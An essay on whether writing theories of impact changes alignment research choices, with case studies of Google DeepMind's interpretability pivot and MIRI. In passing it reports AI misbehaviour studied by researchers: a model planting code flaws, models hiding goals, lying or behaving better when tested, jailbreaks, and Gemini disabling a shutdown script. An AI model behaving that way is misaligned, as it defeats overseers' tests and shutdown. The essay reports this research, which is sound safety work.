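# Does writing down a theory of impact change what alignment researchers work on?

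## What is a theory of impact, and what would show that writing one changed a decision?

A theory of impact is a written account of how a piece of research will lead to a good outcome. It sets out the steps between the two and the assumptions behind each step. The term is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Much alignment research concerns dangers from systems that do not exist yet, so a researcher may spend a year on an experiment whose benefit, if any, will come years later and through other people's decisions. Training programmes, funders and senior researchers therefore urge people to write down how their work should lead to a benefit, arguing that those who do so choose better projects.

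If writing down a theory of impact changes what researchers work on, some researchers must have dropped, redirected or started a project that they would not have otherwise. A researcher who carries on with the same project and describes it better may have benefited, perhaps by getting a grant, but has not changed their decision about what to work on.

### An invented project

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of alignment that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Suppose two researchers in this field want to spend six months building a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe should raise an alarm when an AI model deliberately writes a flaw into software. Their theory of impact might look like this.

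| Part | In the invented project |
|---|---|
| Threat | A company uses an AI model to write its software. The model plants security flaws on purpose, and the flaws look like honest code. |
| Project | Train the probe on small open models into which the researchers have built this behaviour, so that they know the right answer in every case. |
| Intermediate steps | The probe works on the small models, then on a large commercial one. The company runs it on all the code that the model writes. Engineers inspect whatever sets off the alarm and remove the flaws. |
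| User of the result | The company's security team, which has to install the probe and act on it. |
| Assumptions | Planted flaws leave a similar trace in small and large models. The company gives access to the model's internals. Engineers do not learn to ignore the alarms. The probe catches flaws that a simpler check would miss. |

If the last assumption is false, there is no reason to do the project. The simpler check might be a second AI model that just reads the code. *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise for interpretability researchers from a 2023 workshop, has researchers ask whether each intended use needs the model's internals or whether other approaches would do. Our two researchers could test this in about a week by planting 200 flaws and setting both methods to the same rate of false alarms. If the code reader catches 170 flaws and the probe catches only 150 of those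 same 170, the probe has added nothing and the project should end.

The researchers could reply that the probe costs less to run than a second model. That may be true, but it is a different theory of impact, and it depends on the assumption that cost is what keeps companies from checking their code. Writing the theory down may have redirected the researchers if they now ask a security team about cost and reshape the project around the answer, but not if they just rewrite the sentence and carry on as before.

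### From job training to alignment

"Theory of change" is the older name for a theory of impact, and it comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators of anti-poverty schemes write out the theory behind each scheme and then collect data on every step. One of her examples was a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. For the course to work, they have to hear of it, sign up, attend and learn something. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist in the area, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay.

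Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, adopted the tool from charities and development aid. The *Theory of change* page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives guidance on writing one, including that every step should make clear who has to act. Michael Aird's *Workshop: Building a Theory of Change for Your Research* (2022) applied the tool to research projects. His slides are on the reading list in MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for a document that new alignment researchers write in the MATS training programme. By then the idea was already in use within alignment under the newer name "theory of impact". Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collected nineteen, one of which was just the question of whether a theory of impact is needed at all.

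### What the advocates claim

The most direct statement of the claim is *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. It advises researchers to work backwards from the outcome to today's task and come up with at least one concrete story that connects them. The story will almost certainly not come true in detail, but the researcher can check whether each step is realistic. In one example, a researcher tests an AI company's models for dangerous biological capabilities. According to the essay, the biggest assumption in that story is that the company might well slow down or add safeguards because of the results. Someone who doesn't believe this has far less reason to take the job than someone who does. A footnote gives the purpose as "so you can decide whether or not to pivot".

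The same essay says a researcher cannot use the exercise to find out which project is best. Talking to friends and family about extinction risk passes, for example, because they are members of the public and politicians listen to the public. So the exercise can only rule out projects with no route to the goal. A determined researcher can probably find a route for almost any project, which is a reason to expect few changed decisions even among people who do the exercise honestly.

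Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, goes further and recommends using a theory of change to choose between thesis topics. Its worked example in AI safety is odd, though, because the project itself changes between the first two versions. The first is a thesis on mechanistic interpretability, and the only reason given for it is that AI safety is important. The second, which the guide calls much stronger, is a thesis that compares safety protocols for deploying AI models. If a real student switched projects because of the writing, that would be a clear case of a changed choice, but the guide presents the switch as an improvement in the theory. The third version keeps the comparison of protocols and adds that the student will gain skills and contacts even if the company ignores the findings. This may well be true, but it also means that hardly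 any finding could now end the project.

Nanda expresses more doubt about the tool than either guide does. Looking back on his list, he wrote that he goes back and forth on how much it helps to think about theories of impact day to day, rather than just trying to do good science. He would rather have several in mind than reason backwards from one fragile theory. He does not discuss the drawback that a researcher with nineteen routes to impact loses little when one of them closes, so the work depends on no single assumption and no single finding would stop it.

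### Thinking, writing, showing and testing

Evidence that writing down a theory of impact changes what researchers work on is hard to interpret, because writing is rarely the only thing they do. A researcher may also think about impact for years beforehand, show the text to other people, and test its assumptions by experiment. Any of these might make her change course, so a change after writing doesn't by itself show that the writing caused it.

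Weiss reported that programme developers she had worked with sometimes found setting out their theory as valuable as the evaluation itself, because it helped them "re-think their practices". But an evaluator was drawing the theory out of them, and they had to agree on it with their colleagues, so the conversation may have prompted the rethinking. The 2023 workshop was mostly conversation too. Participants picked the impact stories that excited them and discussed how a couple of these might fail. The organiser came away with a better idea of what motivated some of them, but that doesn't show that anyone took up a new project.

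At MATS the writing comes bundled with an audience. The fellow's mentor reads the plan, MATS staff read it, and a funder may read it as well. A fellow who then switches project may simply be taking the mentor's advice. (And if the audience is the only reason for writing, the writing may change nothing.)

Testing is the easiest of these to confuse with writing, because a test often leads researchers to drop a project. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for instance, credits experiments on measurable tasks for its decision to cut back work on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). In programme evaluation, Birckmayer and Weiss (*Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, 2000) reviewed six published theory-based evaluations and found at least one that had identified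 unnecessary parts of a programme, but it had to gather data to do so. In the invented probe example, too, the comparison on the 200 planted flaws decides whether the project continues. The writing deserves credit only if the researchers would otherwise have run that comparison months later or never.

### Four tests of attribution

Suppose the two researchers write their theory of impact in January and give up the probe in March. Four tests help to decide whether writing the theory led them to give up the probe.

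The test of order is whether the theory was written before the decision. If the researchers had privately given up at Christmas and wrote the document later to explain themselves, its date doesn't show that writing it changed their minds. A theory written after the choice of a project fails the test for that choice, though it could still lead to a later one. Researchers often write the theory after choosing the project. Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he listed the reasons for interpretability, and MATS asks fellows for "a justification of why you chose this project". Revision makes the order harder to establish. The EA Forum's warning against "setting and forgetting" a theory of change is sound advice for a charity, but a document that researchers keep updating will match their latest decision, so an outsider needs the dated drafts to tell which came first.

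The test of content is whether the document included the reason the researchers acted on. If it contained a warning that engineers would ignore the alarms, but the researchers stopped because the code reader did just as well as the probe, the warning does not meet this test.

Researchers can write down in advance the correct reason for stopping a project without the writing having affected their decision, so other possible causes need to be tested separately. Suppose an AI company releases a code reader in February that catches nearly every planted flaw. Researchers who had written nothing would have stopped their projects too. A change in what funders want or the loss of a colleague could have the same effect.

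The comparison test is whether similar people who did not write a theory of impact chose differently. The researchers fail it if another team with the same sort of probe and no document also gives up in March. The comparison can mislead if the teams were different to begin with. People who already doubt their project may be more likely to write a theory of impact, and they probably quit more often whatever they write.

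Dated drafts and interviews let an outsider check whether a single team wrote its theory of impact before changing its decision, whether the change follows from what the theory says, and whether something else could explain the change. Weiss similarly argued that tracing a social programme's effects in small steps makes it more plausible that the programme, rather than outside events, caused them. A single case can do little more than make a causal claim more plausible, and estimating the size of the effect requires a comparison.

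### One hundred teams that write

In an invented example, a lottery picks 100 of 200 teams to write a theory of impact, and the teams are alike in every way that matters. Within a year, 20 of the teams that write one change course. So do 15 of the other 100, because projects fail and people move on anyway. Writing therefore raises the share of teams that change course by 5 percentage points. Unless writing also keeps some teams on their old course, about 15 of the 20 would have changed without it, but all 20 could sincerely say that writing prompted the change.

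Now suppose that a team publishes an account only when it wrote a theory of impact and then changed course. The 80 teams that wrote and carried on have nothing to tell. The 15 that changed without writing have a story, but there is no theory of impact in it. A reader of the published accounts sees 20 successes out of 20, where the real gain is 5 in 100. If the writing had no effect whatever, the reader would see 15 out of 15 and be just as impressed. Collecting more accounts of the same kind does not help. (Nor does any of this counting tell us whether the new projects were better than the old ones.)

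Effects this small are not unusual, even for well-regarded programmes. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants had jobs than of a control group. After five years, some of the difference had faded. Without the control group, every participant with a job would have looked like a success.

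Even a well-run study of the 200 invented teams would not settle the question. If writing had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about a third of the time. To detect a 5-point effect with reasonable reliability, a study would need roughly 900 teams in each group. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the kind of interpretability that the DeepMind team now favours. Alignment research will not have 1,800 comparable teams any time soon. It can provide mostly single cases, some with good records, so measured rates have to come from larger fields such as science funding and development aid.

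## Did written impact analysis turn Google DeepMind's interpretability team away from its original goal?

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has documented its change of direction more fully than most alignment groups. In early 2024 the team hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and it was putting much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do so. By the end of 2025 it had cut back the SAE work, given up the goal and urged other researchers to do the same. The team did change what it chose to work on, but people had by then been writing about interpretability's theories of impact for more than three years, and for most of that time the team carried on as before. It changed course after a series of disappointing experiments. It is unclear whether the researchers would have run those experiments, or cared about the results, without a stated goal.

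### Two years of arguments

Nanda, who now leads the team, published his list of nineteen theories of impact in 2022, before he took that role. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, responded with an essay called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He began with Nanda's list and went on to criticise most of the reasons people gave for doing interpretability. For instance, he argued that catching a deceptive model by inspecting its internals, as many researchers hoped to do, was out of reach, and that other precautions against deception looked more workable.

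This essay criticized Nanda's own list, so if written analysis of impact redirects research, it should have had some effect on the team. Instead, the team committed further to this research. Anthropic, a rival AI company, published *Towards Monosemanticity* that autumn, and SAEs became the approach the field invested in most. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

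The team did have at least an outline of a theory of impact for this work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers thought an SAE might translate any of a network's internal activity into parts that people could understand, which would make much else in interpretability easier. They judged progress by how closely the parts, added back together, matched the original activity, and by how few parts were needed. New designs improved these measures. A perfect match would have been extremely useful, but nobody could say how a slightly better imperfect match would help.

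The team's work depended on the assumption that SAEs with better scores would be more useful, and for months the team didn't test it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the pivot post came out, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team changed direction when it stopped asking whether it was on the way to a full translation of the model and started asking what it could do with SAEs.

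### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's main test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs could ever serve ambitious purposes, SAEs should already enable something that was hard to do without them. So they looked for a measurable task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs plausibly had an advantage.

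They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in what users type to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (wording that tricks a model into complying). The baseline was a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity. The SAE version could use only one or a handful of the SAE's components. The researchers predicted that this restriction would help, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and should therefore work better on prompts unlike any it had seen.

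The model was Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind, and then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. It also added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that asks the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The team scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

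The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single SAE component did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 components, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

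A further check suggests that some of the trouble came from the SAEs discarding information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers added the SAE's parts back together and trained a linear probe on the result instead of on the original activity. The probe's score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with retrained SAEs.

Smith and colleagues admit that the comparison was not quite fair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE components, they noticed one that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They cleaned up the data, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found accidental patterns of this kind with simple methods that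 don't use an SAE.

A more awkward problem with the experiment as a test of SAEs is that, in hindsight, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE ought to win. "Harmful intent" may not break down neatly into a few concepts, since it depends on what the people labelling the examples considered harmful. An SAE might also pick out accidental patterns in the data as cleanly as real ones, in which case a small probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The failed prediction is still evidence, but it is weaker because the team no longer trusts the reasoning behind it.

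The team called its result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on", so its change of direction also depended on other negative results. Kantamneni's group had compared SAE probes with simple baselines across many datasets and found that the SAE probes rarely did better, and mainly when many of the labels were wrong. A follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, described these results as substantially more negative than the group's earlier ones and warned that the standard SAE score may be a poor guide to usefulness. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were among the paper's authors, so this was not fully independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues had found SAEs disappointing for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its internal activity.

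SAEs also did badly at unlearning, which aims to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon. Farrell and colleagues tried using SAEs for this, and Smith's team counts their result as negative but gives no figures. Farrell's set-up became one of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs.

Researchers at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, and others had some success using them to audit models. But the DeepMind team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat simple methods should be easier to find. It decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, keep them as a tool for exploring data and models, and tell other researchers that the field had probably over-invested in them.

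### From the tool to the goal

The March decision concerned only one technique, SAEs. The team planned instead to study what changes inside a model during training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer. All of this was still interpretability work, and the team said it might return to SAEs if someone made progress on their main faults.

In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda went further and told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. He had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He wasn't sure that the expected value of a career in interpretability had fallen much, because the modest projects now looked much better to him than before.

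*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* formally announced the pivot at the beginning of December and gave several reasons for it. Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both at DeepMind and elsewhere. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act on their own and reason at length. Models had also become more interesting, since some now showed behaviour that safety researchers had previously only speculated about. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind set out new theories of change. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The first is a "science of misalignment", which should allow researchers to establish why a model did something harmful. If a model plants a security flaw in important code, for example, it matters a great deal whether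 it was scheming or just confused.

The team has continued more of its earlier work than the announcement might suggest. On 22 December, three weeks after the pivot post, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of ready-made SAEs. This is consistent with keeping SAEs as a tool, and much of the work may well have been under way before the post. The team also wrote that it didn't particularly care whether people called it a mechanistic interpretability team. By mid-2026, it had renamed its series of reports from *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* to *GDM Interp Progress Updates*.

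### Arguments or experiments?

The order of events is the easiest of the four tests of attribution to apply. The 2022 list and Segerie's critique both came before the change, but the team did more SAE work after they appeared, so something else has to explain why it changed course in 2025 rather than 2023. The December post and its companion came more than eight months after the SAE decision, so they can't have caused it. They probably didn't cause the loss of faith in full reverse-engineering either, since Nanda had already described that to Wiblin in July. They could still have shaped the projects the team has started since. The most useful document would be a note from early 2024 on what SAEs had to achieve for the work to continue. If one exists, the team has not published it.

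The team changed direction because much simpler methods did better at useful tasks. Segerie's argument overlaps only loosely with this reason, which is closer to what colleagues had been telling the team for years. In the acknowledgements of the pivot post, the team thanks Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment work, "for being right about many of these points well before we were". It also lists nine other people who had made the points earlier and says there were many others. Segerie is not named.

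This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good argument about impact is enough to redirect research. The right arguments were available, and one of the people making them ran the team's wider group, yet the team says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs "with any confidence" without proxy tasks. The arguments may have worked slowly. The team says its views formed over years of conversation, and Shah is an author of the SAE report, so his scepticism may be part of the reason the team ran the test. If so, a persistent colleague deserves at least as much credit as anything written.

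Other causes could have produced the same change. Comparing a new method with a simple baseline is ordinary practice in machine learning and doesn't require a theory of impact. Other groups were reporting negative results. Models had also changed, and their behaviour had become more interesting to study. One commenter on the pivot post had left mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier because the ambitious version didn't seem to be working. An outsider might also suspect that Google pressed the team to produce something useful. The team denies this and says it has a lot of autonomy, which is hard to check from outside.

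This evidence suggests that the experiments changed the team's direction, but there is also a good case that the written analysis did. In early 2024, new SAE designs kept improving on the measures the team was using. Someone who mainly wanted to know how networks represent concepts could have taken the harmful-intent result as an interesting fact about harmful intent and carried on. The result counted against SAEs only for people who wanted a tool for making AI safer and accepted that such a tool should already show some use. Smith and colleagues wrote down that premise, and without it the experiment gave no reason to stop working on SAEs.

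This reading is probably right about the goal, but it gives less support to the claim that writing down a theory of impact changed the team's work. According to the pivot post, the team's ultimate goal was always to help AGI go well, even in its reverse-engineering days, when its day-to-day aim was deep understanding. The team lacked a task that connected the two and that its work could fail at. The team also writes that it would follow roughly the same approach if it had different goals, because feedback helps with most long-term aims. On that account, the theory of impact helps the team choose tasks, but the habit of testing against tasks led it to shut down the SAE programme.

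An advocate of writing could answer that the team wrote the wrong thing. If someone had written in late 2023, "We stop if SAEs can't beat a linear probe by next summer," the team might have saved months. The team does believe that its progress was much slower than it could have been. But the useful part would then be a stopping rule with a date, which the list of nineteen theories had not produced.

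### Theory of change, North Star, proxy task

The team now tries to build such a test into each project. For what it calls a focused project, the researchers begin with a theory of change and use it to pick a "North Star", a goal that would be a real step towards AGI going well. They usually can't study this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can attempt on an existing model. The post's check on this choice is whether success at the task would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task.

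If the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers, one possible North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, one group of researchers can train a present-day model to have a secret goal, and a second group that doesn't know the goal can try to find it. Another North Star is to detect deception in future systems, and its proxy might be to catch today's models lying about, say, having faked a test. The team is wary of this second proxy because it is hard to establish that a natural example really is deception. A lie detector could also do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they should lie, while missing any that lie strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a friendly review of the post, describes the main danger of the approach as the tendency of a proxy to drift further from the goal it stands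 for the harder researchers optimise it.

In exploratory projects, the researchers start somewhere likely to be fruitful, such as the reasoning of a new model, and follow their curiosity for a fixed period. Only then do they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction looks promising, and to drop it if it doesn't. It recommends allowing at most one extension, also with a fixed end, and discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

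This procedure could end projects, but the post doesn't give a count of those it has ended, and its worked examples are nearly all successes. In one of them, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every one of its training examples. They went through several failed methods and datasets before one worked, but kept the same theory of change and essentially the same proxy task throughout. The theory seems to have helped by keeping them on the same problem, which may be valuable, rather than by changing what they worked on.

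The post's clearest example of a project that ended early had little to do with a theory of impact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team wanted to know whether this was a sign of something sinister. A researcher started by reading the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team ended the project there and never used its more elaborate tools. Nanda told Wiblin that his manager had considered the question boring from the start.

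The most direct testimony that stating a goal helps comes from researchers who searched through the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training. They could have looked for almost anything, and they say the work was much less productive before they had a North Star in mind. This claim isn't based on measurement, but it is at least about the goal's effect on the work. The theory's contribution to the two-week rule is harder to see, because a deadline and a frank outsider would probably end many projects even if nobody had written about AGI.

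### The same arguments, other choices

Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic makes rather little use of proxy tasks, but its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which opens the pivot post, is some of the best evidence for their value. Anthropic had tested the model for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 percent, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Lindsey's team took the difference in internal activity between a prompt that described a test and one that described real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour came back at a rate of about 8 percent. SAEs did not outperform this simple method.

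The DeepMind team sees this as an example of what a well-chosen proxy task can do. But according to the same post, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team usually takes an interesting question and tries things until they understand what is going on.

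Another of Lindsey's projects, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to that character. They arrived at a concrete task only after that, which was to test whether keeping activity along that direction high would make the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team concedes in its pivot post that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks at the outset. A strict two-week limit could also have ended it. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that most of the post's readers have neither.

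Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, read the case for the pivot and kept the ambitious goal. Within days, on 5 December 2025, he published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal view. He defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and thinks claims that it is dead are greatly exaggerated. He argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of the mechanisms inside models, and cites his own team's recent work on networks with very few connections. He too has a theory of impact, and the first reason he gives for wanting this understanding is that it makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a model.

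Gao's reply is the closest this case comes to a comparison test, and it doesn't support the idea that written impact analysis turned the team away from its goal. Two groups of specialists argued openly about impact, with access to the same published results, and one left the goal while the other stayed. They differ mainly over whether full understanding is achievable. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pressed Gao on this, objecting that no human could hold all the detail that an AI system absorbs from the world. Writing the theory down makes this disagreement clear but doesn't show who is right.

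The comparison isn't clean, because Gao's team had encouraging results from its own research while Nanda's had a year of disappointment, and people tend to continue with what is working. A third reply, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, holds that each camp gets something important right but also misses something, and it credits the pragmatists with insisting on actual behaviour and data.

### Does this kind of reasoning drive out basic science?

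In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to its talk of theories of change, comparative advantage and work that proves useful within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Most other critics of theories of impact suspect that they change nothing. In a deliberately provocative version of his argument, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

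Ngo's complaint extends beyond one team. He thinks much of AI safety has stopped trying to solve the problem and now produces evidence meant to persuade politicians. When others pushed back, he distinguished three kinds of work: work whose benefit comes mainly through politics, engineering that makes models somewhat better behaved, and science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more of the science. In his view, ambitious interpretability was that kind of science, while pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may become political work. For instance, a project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could end up providing better evidence to show politicians and the heads of AI companies.

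Shah replied that plenty of people believe they can reduce the risk substantially without a deep theory of intelligence. He wrote that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was dismissing. He listed several current lines of engineering, including monitoring models' written reasoning, any of which he thinks could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Ngo answered that he often can't tell whether such work helps or harms on balance. Shah accepted that any given piece might do harm, but expects the total effect to be clearly positive.

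A short comment, apparently by Nanda, agreed with Shah. Its author doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thinks a great shift in understanding might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time. The pivot post grants that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, reports disagreement within the team about how much of it to do, and says that some of the field should ideally pursue it. But because researchers enjoy such work, the authors expect that there is already too much of it, and they want the next researcher to move away from it.

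Wei Dai, whose own curiosity led him to early work on cryptocurrency, disputed the other half of Ngo's claim. He agreed that curiosity drives discovery, but pointed out that it also drove the AI progress that worried everyone in the discussion. He would therefore hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, since a researcher who doesn't think hard about strategy can do harm without noticing. Ngo answered that AI researchers had once been trying to understand cognition, but stopped when the field began to pursue measurable performance. If he is right, the problem was too little curiosity. He also asked Dai where careful reasoning about consequences had gone well. Dai's examples included the theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on policy, but he admitted that humans are very bad at such reasoning, which Ngo thought was a reason to rely on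 it less.

Both sides assume that reasoning about impact changes what people work on. Ngo's evidence is a list of research areas he considers unambitious and his sense that effective altruism led his generation away from fundamental science. He doesn't name a researcher who gave up a promising line of basic research after working out its theory of impact. The DeepMind team did give up an ambitious goal, but only after its work had gone badly for a year. The effect Ngo fears could also happen without anyone changing their mind, if funders and employers select people who already think in terms of impact.

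Proxy tasks could cause the same harm in a more specific way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay by a blogger, points out that studying a model's internals takes resources, and that under the pivot this work has to compete with less demanding methods that ignore the internals altogether. Projects survive if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone learned something from the projects. By that standard, the SAE that exposed the question-mark problem lost to the linear probe it had helped train.

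## Have other alignment organisations dropped, redirected or started work after such an analysis?

Three other alignment organisations have published enough about their plans for outsiders to look for signs that writing the plans down changed what they worked on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up its main research programme in 2020 and later turned from research towards politics. Ought moved from experiments on human reasoning to a software product. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes out safety arguments to find the gaps in them, and the institute funds work on those gaps.

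MIRI stopped a programme in 2020 for a reason that matches an assumption it had written down two years earlier, but disappointing results would probably have ended the programme anyway. Ought's product already had users when Ought published its theory of change. Of the three, AISI's method is the most likely to have started new projects, though one of its early results concerns a problem that the same researchers had been working on for years.

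### MIRI's first reversal

MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Once he looked into how to make such an AI friendly, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation switched to alignment.

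Advocates of theories of impact hope for this kind of change. The founders' plan depended on an assumption, one of them examined it, and the organisation changed its purpose without needing an experiment. But the account comes from a strategy update posted two decades later (MIRI, 2024), and MIRI doesn't mention there whether Yudkowsky worked this out on paper. The case is good evidence that thinking about impact can change an organisation's direction, but it doesn't show whether writing the reasoning down makes a difference.

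### The programme of 2017

In 2017 MIRI began new research directions. Developers usually build AI by gradient descent, which improves a neural network through a huge number of small adjustments, and nobody is sure how the finished network works. MIRI's researchers wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start.

In 2015, MIRI wrote about how it might pursue several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. MIRI (2017) announced that it was going ahead because its view of the strategic landscape had changed. But its finances were also improving, and one of its researchers, Benya Fallenstein, had already been working on a forerunner of the new programme for a year or two, so the 2015 plan may have made little difference.

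The nearest thing to a theory of impact for the new work is MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), a post signed by Nate Soares, who then ran the organisation. Its central idea is "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares admitted that he couldn't say precisely what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and he took this as a sign that the field wasn't ready to do it.

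The route to impact starts with a small group that clears up such confusions and distils what it has understood until other people can use it, much as Maxwell turned Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes into a few equations. The people who build AGI then use the ideas. All of this has to happen before anyone builds AGI by other means. Soares thought it very possible that MIRI would be in time, and reported that none of his colleagues expected the research to die out soon.

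Soares was vaguer about how anyone would notice if it did. He granted that the evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to back them. MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but in his long discussion of the research he didn't list them or give a date by which the programme should have achieved one.

The same post announced that MIRI would keep most of its results secret, partly because it feared they might help people build more capable AI. MIRI also expected to find important insights faster if its researchers spent less time on exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Advocates of written theories of impact, by contrast, usually assume that explaining the work improves it. MIRI accepted that its secrecy would make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

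MIRI wrote down forecasts of its own progress and graded them. For 2016 it expected significant progress on two topics, value learning and error tolerance, and not much on a third, Vingean reflection, which concerns how a system can reason about one smarter than itself. It instead made significant progress on Vingean reflection and not much on the other two. In *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018), MIRI counted this as several failed predictions and warned that its new, broader categories made its record look better than it was. Few research groups are this candid. But the forecasts didn't specify when to stop work on a topic, so MIRI could miss one without having to reconsider the topic.

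### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new directions but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the reason was that the project was moving too slowly, given that AGI might not be far off and the problem was very hard, so it was worth giving up for one with a real chance. Some of the staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and the rest explored different ideas.

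MIRI clearly changed what it chose to work on, and the case does well on two of the four tests of attribution. The 2018 account came before the change and included the reason MIRI acted on, since its whole route to impact depended on finishing before AGI arrived. None of the documents that preceded DeepMind's pivot matches DeepMind's decision as closely.

MIRI would have known about the deadline without the 2018 account, since by its own description it had been working against one for many years. Slow progress would still have looked like a reason to stop even if Soares had never written the post.

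MIRI also gave its researchers' new living arrangements as a cause. During the pandemic, many of them moved into shared houses in fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked together. According to MIRI, research there felt faster. People got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle an important question, and changed course more often as a result. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. This was an impression, and researchers who liked their new surroundings may have overrated the effect, but MIRI attributed the change to conversation and experiments and didn't mention a document. Lack of money can't explain the decision, because MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

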